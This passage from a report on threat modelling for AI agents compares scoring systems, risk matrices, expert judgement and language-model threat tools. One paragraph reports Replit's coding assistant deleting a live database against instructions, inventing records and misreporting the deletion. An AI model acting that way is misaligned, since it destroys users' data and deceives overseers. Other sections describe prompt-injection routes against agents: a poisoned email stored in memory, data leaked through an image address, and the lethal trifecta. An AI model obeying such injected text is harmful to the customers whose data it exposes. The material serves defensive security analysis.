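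The raters' preparation also differed. The payment raters had a rubric written for one protocol and practised with it. In the CVSS survey, about 30% of respondents had never read the official documentation, and those who consulted it while scoring chose the correct values more often. Some CVSS users also worked backwards from the score they wanted, including one who admitted choosing an arbitrary value for a metric to force the score into the Low band. The payment raters could not easily do that, because they never saw a score.

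The scoring systems account for some of the difference. CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate metrics for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. AIVSS averages the CVSS score with a score for the agent, so if two raters differ by a full point on CVSS but agree about the agent, their AIVSS scores differ by less than half a point, which often leaves the band unchanged.

Neither study tested these explanations separately. In a fair comparison, two groups would rate the same threats, one with the AIVSS rubric and practice examples and the other with only the ordinary documentation. Repeating the ratings several months later would show whether the payment raters are as consistent over time as they were with one another.

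### How the formula changes the ratings

The choice of scoring formula can matter more than the choice of rater. OWASP replaced the average in version 0.8 of AIVSS. The CVSS score is now a starting point, and the agent factors close part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS score + (10 − CVSS score) × sum of factors / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

Two of the payment threats show the effect. The first is the malicious listing. The second is the reuse of a valid payment authorisation, which has a CVSS score of 8.9 and factors that add up to 4.0 with one shopping agent or 5.0 with several. With the same inputs, the two formulas give these results:

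| Threat | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious listing | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Reused authorisation, one agent | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Reused authorisation, several agents | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

This comparison is rough because version 0.8 also replaces one of the factors, planning, with reliance on natural language, so someone would have to rate the threats again. But the new ratings would hardly matter for the reused authorisation, because with a CVSS score of 8.9 and no defences, half a point on a single factor is enough to make the threat Critical. Raters would agree almost automatically, and their agreement would provide little information about the agent.

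The new formula moves some of the disagreement to the mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The malicious listing scores 9.4, 7.8 or 6.3 with these values, so whether it is rated Critical, High or Medium depends on how the analyst judges the defences. OWASP says the framework's designers agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value.

Version 0.8 defines the factor levels better. Memory, for example, scores 0 if the agent keeps nothing, 0.5 if it remembers within a session and 1 if it remembers between sessions. Anybody who checked the booking agent's settings would give it a 1. The score for unpredictability still depends on whether the analyst judges the agent's guardrails to be "strict" or "weak".

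OWASP also warns that equal differences in AIVSS scores do not represent equal differences in real harm. It tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses a band boundary. This rule is convenient for setting deadlines but hard to justify as measurement, since a half-point difference on one factor can move a threat across the boundary.

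Switching to another scoring system changes ratings even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted vulnerabilities into levels using CVSS and several alternatives, including EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. CVSS agreed with each alternative about as often as chance would produce (kappa between −0.01 and 0.01). This disagreement does not mean any of the systems is wrong, because a severe flaw may be unlikely to attract attackers. But a team that compares scores from different systems, or from different versions of AIVSS, may mistake a difference in method for a difference in risk.

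### The faults of risk matrices

Even analysts who agree on every rating can rank threats in the wrong order if the method for combining them is poor. MATRA and MAESTRO's playbook both combine likelihood with impact or severity in a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that such matrices have mathematical faults that careful rating can't remove.

An invented version of the booking deployment illustrates the most serious one. Low likelihood means under 10% a year, Moderate 10–50% and High over 50%. Low impact means a cost under $1,000, Moderate $1,000–$20,000 and High over $20,000. The analyst scores the levels 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies the likelihood score by the impact score, as in MATRA. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost.

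| Threat | Probability in a year | Cost | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends duplicate messages | 90% | $1,500 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $1,350 |
| The agent gives wrong refund deadlines | 20% | $2,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $400 |
| A customer steals the records | 8% | $100,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | $8,000 |

The theft has by far the largest expected loss, 20 times that of the wrong deadlines, but it has the lowest score, 3 compared with 4 for the deadlines. MATRA rates both as Moderate, so a team that looked only at bands would treat them as equals. The team would deal first with the duplicate messages, which would be rated High.

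Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of a risk matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the weekly leak higher, although the frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper traces such errors to treating labels as quantities. Likelihood 3 is higher than likelihood 1, but not necessarily three times as high, so the product of likelihood and severity has no clear meaning.

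Cox also calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. In the invented matrix, an 11% chance of losing $1,100 and a 49% chance of losing $19,000 both score 4, although the second expected loss is about 77 times the first.

Cox's last criticism is that people who believe the same things about a threat can rate it differently. Suppose two analysts agree that a leak would cost $5,000 nine times out of ten and $200,000 otherwise. One considers the usual outcome and rates the impact Moderate, while the other considers the average, $24,500, and rates it High. They disagree about what the scale means, so more evidence about leaks would not resolve their disagreement.

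### How much the faults matter in practice

A risk matrix can be worse than random when the more frequent hazards are also the less severe ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's reasoning with a matrix in which frequency and severity are each either low or high. The risk is Low if both are low and Medium if only one is high.

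Suppose that severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, that values below 0.5 count as low, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it Low, but its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so the matrix rates it Medium, but its risk is 0.035. Every Low hazard then has a risk above 0.125, and every Medium hazard has a risk of 0.125 or less. Anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a Low and a Medium risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

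Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the theory requires. Risks rated Low differed by as much as a factor of 1,000, but every risk rated Medium was larger than every risk rated Low. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not base decisions on a matrix alone.

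That conclusion seems fair for agents too. Nearly all the scenarios in the published threat model of the booking deployment have High impact, so they lack the strong negative correlation behind Cox's worst case. The wide range within a category is the greater danger there. "High" could cover both an afternoon without bookings and the loss of every customer's records, and the developer couldn't tell from the matrix which to prevent first.

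### Words or numbers

Krisper would replace matrices with quantities throughout. An analyst would estimate a plausible range for how often an event happens and another for how much it costs. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from these ranges and calculate the chance that the year's losses exceed any given amount.

One advantage is that the developer can compare a control's benefit with its price. Suppose a filter on outgoing email cuts the chance of the $100,000 theft from 8% to 2% a year. That reduces the expected loss by $6,000 a year, so the filter is worth buying at $3,000. In the invented matrix, both probabilities are Low, so the score stays at 3 and the filter looks useless.

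An analyst who gives a likelihood as a number also has to say what it refers to. Without that, one analyst may rate three harmful commands in 100 trials as Low and another as High because the first is thinking of a single command and the second of a whole year. If the developer asks for 50 database commands a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful command in that year is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%.

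Quantifying test results also shows how little a test has established. Three failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Over 50 commands, the chance of at least one error would then be between 27% and 99%.

The usual reply is that most of the numbers in a threat model do not come from trials. Nobody has counted how many of the platform's customers would try to steal records, so the 8% is an analyst's opinion, just as "Low" was. Multiplying it by an estimated cost gives $8,000, which looks like an accounting figure. Another analyst might say 2% and get $2,000, but with the matrix both would have written "Low" and appeared to agree.

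This reply is correct about where the numbers come from, but it is a weak defence of using words. The analysts already disagreed by a factor of four, and using the same word hid this. Switching to numbers may well lower the measured agreement between analysts, but it lets them discuss their disagreement.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the quantitative approach to AI-assisted attacks by criminals. The researchers recruited a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. For each factor in a model of an attack, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their reasons, then estimated a second and final time. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the experts discuss their first estimates as a group and that the order of the questions is meant to reduce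 overconfidence.

The procedure makes judgement explicit but still requires a lot of it. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each one for five levels of AI capability, making 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. A benchmark task represents each level, so experts have to infer how much an AI system that can solve that task would help a real criminal, which no test result measures directly. The capability scale is also still coarse, with only five levels.

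To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask the experts about factors that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. This is sensible, because AI could raise such a probability by no more than about 18% of its value. But it also means that the final figure depends on the researchers' own estimates as well as the experts'.

Small differences between experts can become large when a model multiplies their estimates. If a risk is the product of five factors and one expert's estimate for each is 1.5 times another's, their results differ by a factor of 7.6. Differences in opposite directions would partly cancel. The ranges at least separate how unsure each expert is from how far the experts disagree, which a word like "Moderate" combines.

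Numbers are therefore easiest to justify where a team can check them. The developer of the booking platform can count harmful commands in a test and look up what past outages cost, instead of relying on opinion. For the chance that a customer turns malicious, a wide range such as 1–20% is more honest than a single percentage. It is also more useful than "Low", because the developer can see whether the email filter would be worth its price at both ends of the range. If a theft costs $100,000 and the filter prevents three quarters of attempts, it would save $750 a year at 1% and $15,000 at 20%. Whether it is worth buying for $3,000 depends on an opinion about how likely a customer is to turn malicious, and no scoring method can supply that.

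## What analyst expertise adds

A threat model of the booking agent draws on knowledge of four things: security, language models and agents, the business and its system, and the threat modelling method. Most teams would want an expert to judge how likely a customer is to turn malicious, but it isn't obvious which kind of expert to ask.

### What each kind of knowledge catches

A specialist in one of these subjects may quickly see a threat that specialists in the others overlook. The following examples are based on the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe.

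| Knowledge of | A threat it helps to catch | Why others might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone steals the database password from the agent's workspace and uses it without the agent | They concentrate on restricting the agent, which does nothing about a stolen password |
| Language models and agents | The agent saves an instruction from a malicious email in its long-term memory and follows it weeks later | They think of each conversation as separate |
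| The business and its system | A wrongly cancelled booking leads to a refund, because the payment program uses the same database | They study the agent's settings, which don't mention the payment program |
| The method | The agent changes its own settings and weakens its security controls | The change does no immediate harm, so they think of it only if they check every asset in turn |

Recognising some threats requires several kinds of knowledge. To identify the leak through a Telegram image, an analyst must know that a request for an image can carry data in its address, that an injected instruction can make the model write such an address, and that Telegram loads the image without the user clicking on it.

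Knowledge of the business also affects the impact ratings, which the system's owner supplies in MATRA. Van hamme and colleagues rate the theft of customer records High because disclosing personal data has legal consequences. A security specialist might know how to steal the records but not how much the theft would harm the developer.

### The case for replacing the expert

A solo developer is unlikely to hire several specialists, and a supporter of frameworks could argue that there is no need to, because a careful developer with a good framework can do the work of a security expert. On this view, experts have already catalogued the relevant threats, somebody who knows the system can match them to its parts, and the remaining steps (looking up the levels, combining the ratings and picking the suggested controls) are mechanical.

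Catalogues are most dependable for well-known threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its list for agentic applications, so anybody who reads that list will think of the malicious support email. But Huang's original layer lists omit prompt injection, and ATFAA omits accidents even though experts reviewed it. A developer has to recognise such gaps to choose between catalogues.

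Standard advice about controls can be incomplete too. Van hamme and colleagues recommend allow-lists, which restrict an agent to approved tools and commands. In 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the allow-list of the coding tool Cursor. Help Net Security explains that an attacker could tamper with the environment in which commands run, so that a harmless command on the list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran approved commands automatically. A developer following the standard advice would have missed this risk.

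### Non-experts with a catalogue

*The role of catalogues of threats and security controls in security risk assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a catalogue can make up for a lack of security expertise. In May 2014, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies spent two days assessing a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the airport through cameras. Each worked alone, and all used the same risk assessment method.

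Ten of them had a catalogue. Some used a specialised one, with 32 threats in 155 pages, and others a general one, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. The remaining five had security knowledge but no catalogue. Two outside experts marked everyone's threats and controls from 1 (Bad) to 5 (Excellent). Labunets gives the average marks in a doctoral thesis:

| Group | People | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
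| No security expertise, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Security expertise, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Security expertise, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |

The statistics in the thesis don't establish De Gramatica and colleagues' conclusion that non-experts with catalogues produced work of the same quality as experts without them. The gap of 0.30 was not statistically significant, but a test on such small groups could easily miss a real difference. Labunets therefore also tested whether the groups were equivalent, meaning that the true gap was less than 0.7 points, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls, where 0.05 is the usual limit).

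Even if the two groups were equal, neither did well. Both averaged between 2, meaning the threats were not specific to the control tower, and 3, meaning only some were related to it.

The argument for replacing the expert with a catalogue depends more on a comparison between people who all had catalogues. In that comparison, security experts scored 1.62 points higher on threats than non-experts. If the catalogues had contained all the necessary expertise, the two groups should have scored about the same. The catalogue also seems to have helped the experts a great deal, since those who had one scored 1.32 points higher on threats than those who didn't (p = 0.02).

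This evidence is suggestive at best. The top group had only four people, and "security expertise" meant that a participant reported some security or privacy experience. Only three of the 15 had ever done risk assessment, and none for more than two years. The experiment also had no group of non-experts working without a catalogue, so it can't show how much the catalogues helped non-experts.

The participants' comments suggest why the experts got more from a catalogue. Experts said they relied on their own experience first, then used the catalogue to check for anything they had forgotten. Non-experts used it as a starting point and worried about navigating it. One participant watched colleagues get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to "the same two or three items". Labunets also found that non-experts couldn't judge the quality of the threats they had picked.

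All 15 professionals worked in air traffic management, yet one marker praised the best entry as the only one that included a threat specific to that field, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. Knowing the field was evidently not enough for people to connect a security failure with its worst consequence. Similarly, the developer of the booking platform could know that cancellations lead to refunds and still not think of refunds when reading a catalogue entry on hallucination.

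An earlier experiment, in February 2014, tested people who lacked both kinds of knowledge. Eighteen master's students, nearly all new to air traffic management, assessed the same tower in pairs. The threats they identified scored an average of 3.33 with the specialised catalogue and 3.08 with the general one. These marks aren't comparable with the non-expert professionals' 2.50, because the markers expected more of the professionals.

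Non-experts who apply a method mechanically may also produce an unbalanced list of threats. Tuma and Mbaka cite earlier studies in which experts covered the STRIDE categories fairly evenly, while non-experts reported mostly tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Those three categories apply to the most parts of a data flow diagram. In the diagram of the booking deployment, they account for 48 of the 67 combinations of part and category to check (72%). A beginner who gave every combination equal attention would produce a similar imbalance, whereas an expert might spend longer on the three places where somebody could gain extra privileges.

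### Whether the remaining steps are mechanical

Choosing controls can be close to mechanical. In the control tower experiment, one participant said that finding controls was "really a mechanical work" once the threat was known, because the catalogue linked threats to controls. Deciding whether a risk was acceptable was harder. One marker rated a participant's controls Bad because the participant had accepted high-impact risks such as radar jamming.

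Rating severity also takes more than a scoring guide. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (2020), Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues had 73 people score 30 software flaws using CVSS version 3. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had used this version to score flaws before. They all attended the same introductory seminar, then had 90 minutes to score the flaws using a scoring guide and a short description of each flaw. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched that of the specialists who maintain CVSS.

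People with security knowledge scored more accurately even after the seminar, which suggests that scoring is not mechanical. Compared with the untrained students, the professionals had 28% to 66% lower odds of error on all seven metrics, and the security students had clearly lower odds on four, by 42% to 64%. Even so, on some metrics people got between 30% and 60% of answers wrong, depending on the group.

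Professional experience added little to formal training. The professionals did clearly better than the security students on only one metric, whether an attack requires the user to do something. Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, those who knew more about attack techniques made fewer errors about how an attacker reaches a system and how complex the attack is. Those with more years in the job made fewer errors about the user's role and the privileges an attacker needs. Neither kind of experience was clearly linked to fewer errors about the damage an attack would cause. These patterns are tentative because they come from only 13 people, who rated their own knowledge.

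Most wrong answers in the study were only one step from the correct one, and the overall severity scores were usually close to the specialists'. A trained beginner may therefore be able to sort flaws roughly by severity.

People find it harder to rate a flaw when its severity depends on the surrounding system. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* (2017) describes an experiment in which 29 master's students adjusted CVSS scores to suit particular networks. The scoring guidelines were significantly harder to apply to a segmented network than to an undivided one. The booking agent's sandbox creates a similar division, since an analyst has to know which tools run inside it before rating any route for stealing records.

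A catalogue can therefore replace much of an expert's recall, but not the judgement needed to apply its contents. Extending this finding to agents is an inference, because none of these experiments compared experts and novices on a threat model of an AI system. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers about how they find threats in *Investigating Threat Modeling Practices in Open-Source Software Projects* (2025), but they didn't compare experts with novices either.

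### How experienced threat modellers work

Experienced analysts often depart from the order a framework prescribes. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down that I'm not*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 security experts who work for or with medical device manufacturers. Between January 2022 and July 2023, each expert looked for threats to two of three imaginary devices: an insulin pump with a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer.

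Some experts started with a threat, others with a control or a danger to the patient. They switched approach during a session, and none worked steadily through a list. They drew heavily on personal experience, especially when discussing controls. They also considered the different ways a hospital or patient might set up the device, and how its use might change over its lifetime.

One of their techniques was to follow a task from beginning to end, which Thompson and colleagues say earlier research on threat modelling had not examined in depth. An analyst who did this for the booking agent, following a cancellation from the developer's Telegram message to the database, the payment program and the customer's inbox, would discover the mistaken refunds. A checklist organised by component could easily separate those steps.

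Thompson and colleagues point out that interviews can't show which approach is most effective. The experts' flexibility could help them find unusual threats, but it could also lead them to skip parts of the system. It probably also makes their threat models harder to reproduce, because two experts with different experiences will follow different leads. The experts were also unsure how to combine patient safety with methods designed for security. Analysts face the same difficulty with agents that can do serious harm without an attacker.

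People seem to learn threat modelling partly by working alongside someone skilled in it. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. Most had learned threat modelling gradually from books and practice. One organisation hired an outside expert, and an employee who shadowed the expert for three months found it very helpful. The expert also didn't share the organisation's habits and assumptions, and so could question them more easily. An outsider would know less about the business, though, so this advantage depends on colleagues who can explain it.

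### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experience improves an expert's judgement only if the expert learns the right lessons from it. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting skilled intuition. The same signs must usually precede the same outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, because patterns recur and players soon discover their mistakes, but long-range political forecasting meets neither.

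Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In a study by Allodi and colleagues, an untrained student scored all seven metrics wrongly for a flaw in fax software but reported being confident. Across the study, confidence was clearly associated with fewer errors on only two metrics, damage to confidentiality and damage to integrity.

Some security rules of thumb hold across many AI agents. Help Net Security describes one from the researcher Simon Willison, called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft through a single injected instruction if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The booking agent has all three properties. Because the rule depends on how language models process text, an expert who has seen it hold in one agent has good reason to expect it to hold in another.

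Other knowledge goes out of date quickly. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects and found that seven released updates at least daily, including one that did so every eight hours on average. An expert who remembers which tools ran inside a sandbox last month may be wrong about the current version. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, so past success is a less reliable guide than it is in chess.

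Analysts get better feedback on some questions than on others. An analyst who wants to know whether a hidden instruction can make the booking agent send out customer records can try it and see the result within minutes, and even repeated trials are quick. An analyst who rates the chance of a customer attempting the theft as Low may wait years to find out. If nobody attempts it, the rating could still have been wrong, because the developer may have been lucky.

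Feedback for the field as a whole has improved considerably. OWASP's 2025 report on the state of agent security described plausible threats, while its 2026 edition contains recorded flaws, suppliers' warnings and reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk. For example, an analyst who worried in 2025 that the email plugin's developer might add harmful code had to argue mainly that it was possible. Help Net Security now reports a real case involving postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside service. Its publisher released 15 clean versions before adding a single line that stole data.

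The 2026 record also includes accidents. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. An analyst can cite this case to justify treating a mistake by the booking agent as seriously as an attack on it.

These records are better evidence that a threat is possible than of how often it occurs. They leave out agents that ran without trouble, so an analyst can't calculate a failure rate from them. The workflow tool n8n has 57 published security warnings and the coding agent Claude Code has 22, but n8n could have more because more people examined it or because its developers report flaws more openly. Coding agents also make up 28 of the 53 projects, so the records may be less informative about an agent that answers customers' email.

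Analysts also need to hear what happened to the systems they assessed. If they never hear about incidents, they can work for years without learning much about how likely different threats are. The Dutch organisations often followed threat modelling with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. These tests can show whether the planned controls work. Other follow-up was mostly ad hoc, and incident responders rarely had time to join threat modelling sessions. Two interviewees said they would be particularly useful there because they know which weaknesses attackers exploit.

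Agent security therefore meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better for some judgements than for others. An experienced tester's sense that an attack will work deserves considerable weight, although the team should still test the attack if it can. The same person's sense of how many customers will try the attack deserves much less, because neither testing nor the incident record provides much feedback on that.

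### Disagreement on principle

Experts can also disagree because they have different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated each response on eight factors, including empathy and potential harm, using a five-point scale with detailed descriptions. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scale and practising together.

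The pooled reliability of a single rater was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the raters and from error. Averaging the three raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.525, which is still only fair by the usual standards.

The differences were systematic, most clearly on how well a response explained the limits of what an AI system can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter rater explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient rater was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

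Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, and that an average of their scores may represent nobody's view. The interviews support this, although people can invent a tidy reason for a rating after giving it. A more specific scale would have removed some of the disagreement. For example, if the instructions had said whether a response needed an explicit reminder, the raters could have applied the rule consistently, though they would still have disagreed about whether it was a good one.

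The study is only an analogy for threat modelling, because the psychiatrists judged single replies to imaginary people, whose later health nobody could observe, while an analyst can test many claims about an agent. Jafari and colleagues also deliberately chose three raters with different backgrounds, so their study shows that such disagreement can occur but not how common it is. The eight people who rated agent payment threats agreed closely using a detailed rubric.

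A similar disagreement could still arise over the booking agent. Help Net Security describes a rule from Meta that an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of the three properties in the lethal trifecta. One expert might apply this rule and require the developer to approve every outgoing email. Another might accept the remaining risk once the agent can write only to approved addresses and a filter checks its output. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much risk a developer may impose on customers who have not consented to it.

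## Language models as threat modellers

A developer who can't hire an expert can get a threat model from a language model within minutes. Aviv and colleagues compared the output of one such tool, STRIDE-GPT, with their own catalogue of payment threats. These tools still depend on human judgement, but some of it enters at different points.

### From a description to a list of threats

As *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes it, STRIDE-GPT has the simplest design. The user supplies a written description, a diagram or a code repository. The tool adds a short prompt that gives the model a task and the role of an expert. The model returns a list of threats with STRIDE categories, possible impacts and suggested controls.

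Auspex, which Crossman and colleagues built at the bank JPMorgan Chase, uses a chain of prompts, and each prompt includes what the model wrote earlier. If the user uploads a diagram, the chain runs as follows:

1. The model describes the diagram in words, including its components, entry points, data flows and security boundaries.
2. It writes a shorter account, then lists the features that matter most for security and the components that the threat model must cover.
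3. The user chooses a role for the model, such as experienced threat modeller or cloud security analyst. Each role has its own prompt, based on the working practices of the bank's security staff.
4. The model lists threats.
5. Further prompts label each threat with its STRIDE categories and the kind of harm it does, and suggest controls.

The user can correct the output along the way.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat-modelling tool for AI agents that adds a seventh category to STRIDE for agent-specific attacks, such as prompt injection. Three vision models separately analyse a diagram of the system, and each produces a list of threats. A fourth model then merges the lists. The fourth model's published prompt contains the lists but not the diagram, so it cannot check the threats against the system.

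These tools depend on human judgement in the system description, the prompts and the decision to accept the results. If the developer's diagram wrongly puts all the booking agent's tools inside the sandbox, the model will probably base its threat list on that mistake. The prompts reflect somebody's view of what a good analyst looks for, and their wording can matter a good deal. *Leveraging LLMs to Generate Threat Profiles* found that prompt design had the strongest effect on quality in a related task, writing profiles of likely attackers. Somebody then has to decide which of the listed threats are real.

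### How experts judged Auspex

Crossman and colleagues ran Auspex on eight of the bank's systems, using GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations behind current ones. For each system, a volunteer expert who had already modelled it by hand judged how realistic each threat was and whether it was a false positive, meaning not an actual threat or not possible. The experts also judged whether the threat descriptions were clear and whether Auspex improved threat modelling when combined with human expertise.

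The experts mostly approved of the tool but marked 85 of the 246 threats (35%) as false positives. They also agreed that 16 of those 85 were realistic, so they apparently understood the two questions differently or answered some carelessly.

The experts could also correct the tool's STRIDE categories, but they changed none for seven of the eight systems. Crossman and colleagues take this to mean that the experts saw little need for changes. This is surprising, because the engineers in the vehicle study argued about where spoofing ends and tampering begins. The experts may have accepted plausible labels because the tool had already supplied them. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the experts to categorise the threats before seeing the tool's labels.

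Crossman and colleagues did not ask the experts what Auspex had missed, although the experts were unusually well placed to answer, since each had a manual threat model of the same system. The researchers also decided not to use those models as a standard, because the experts' practices varied too much. A list that omitted a system's most serious threat could therefore have received full marks.

### Counting what a model missed

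Testing a tool on software with known flaws is one way to measure how much it misses. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) used VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities, ten of them in its AI customer support. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues gave diagrams and descriptions to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

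| Tool and material | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI vulnerabilities, while the best ThreMoLIA settings covered them all, which is an advantage for a team modelling an agent. However, the researchers were testing their own tool, and they didn't count wrong threats, so listing more threats couldn't lower the score. The application might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the application's name to reduce that risk.

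The merged result also shows that capture-recapture can mislead when both lists come from one model. Both lists missed the same five vulnerabilities. If their omissions had been independent, they would have had only one or two in common. The five may be hard for anyone to find, or they may reflect a weakness of the model. If the merged list kept everything, the two lists had 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 vulnerabilities in common, so the estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. A team without the answers would see only this estimate, which suggests that the 58 found are nearly all there are.

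*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reached a more cautious conclusion from a larger test. It compared the output of three models with 745 known threats to 24 systems. The models found plausible threats, including some not among the 745, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

### Sorting threats into STRIDE categories

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested the narrower skill of classifying threats. They described six threats to 5G phone networks to eight small open models and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and four had extra training on telecommunications or security material. The researchers tried 52 configurations, varying the model, the prompt and the method of selecting output words.

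Their main score starts with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They multiplied F1 by the share of usable outputs. An output was unusable if, for example, it contained no STRIDE category or its explanation contradicted its answer.

With greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text, the best score was 68.75%. That configuration found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added seven wrong ones. With sampling, in which chance influences each choice, the researchers ran every prompt ten times and generally kept the categories that appeared in at least five runs. The best score was then 64.71%, with 11 correct labels again but nine wrong ones, two more than with greedy decoding.

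Sampling harmed some of the smallest models much more. One configuration with 1 billion parameters fell from 51.28% to 9.00%, because 70% of its sampled outputs were unusable and the rest were less accurate. The extra training in telecommunications or security did not consistently help.

Somebody who ticked all six STRIDE categories for every threat would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 39% (14/36) and an F1 of 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations scored higher. The test is weak evidence about the much larger models that commercial tools can use, and because it has only six threats, a few labels can change a score considerably. The correct answers also come from a single earlier study, and STRIDE categories overlap, so some of the "wrong" labels may be defensible.

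None of the models expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, even when their output was unusable. A developer would therefore get no warning from the model about which labels to check.

### Variation between runs

Few researchers have measured how much a model's threat list changes when someone repeats the same request. Francisco, Arima and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Manus the same prompts about a real back-end system and ran each prompt three times. Manus did best overall, with strong consistency, but the researchers concluded that people must still check the results, especially the risk ratings. Three runs can miss a good deal of variation, because a threat that appears in half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three and looking completely stable.

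Better measurements exist for a closely related task, finding vulnerabilities in code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. They compared the models' reports with those of Snyk Code, a rule-based scanner that their employer sells.

The models' findings were much more consistent across runs when the scanner had found the same flaw. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that the scanner had not made, only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in just one. These extra findings varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting produced five, none of which appeared in only one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

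A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong, so counting repetitions can't separate real flaws from false ones. In one application, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could inject a database command. The function printed the command without running it, but the code resembled a classic injection flaw. In another application, all 25 runs reported an injection flaw that the scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Models can also miss the same flaws consistently. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 at its high setting had a perfectly stable score, yet in all five runs it missed every flaw that would let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

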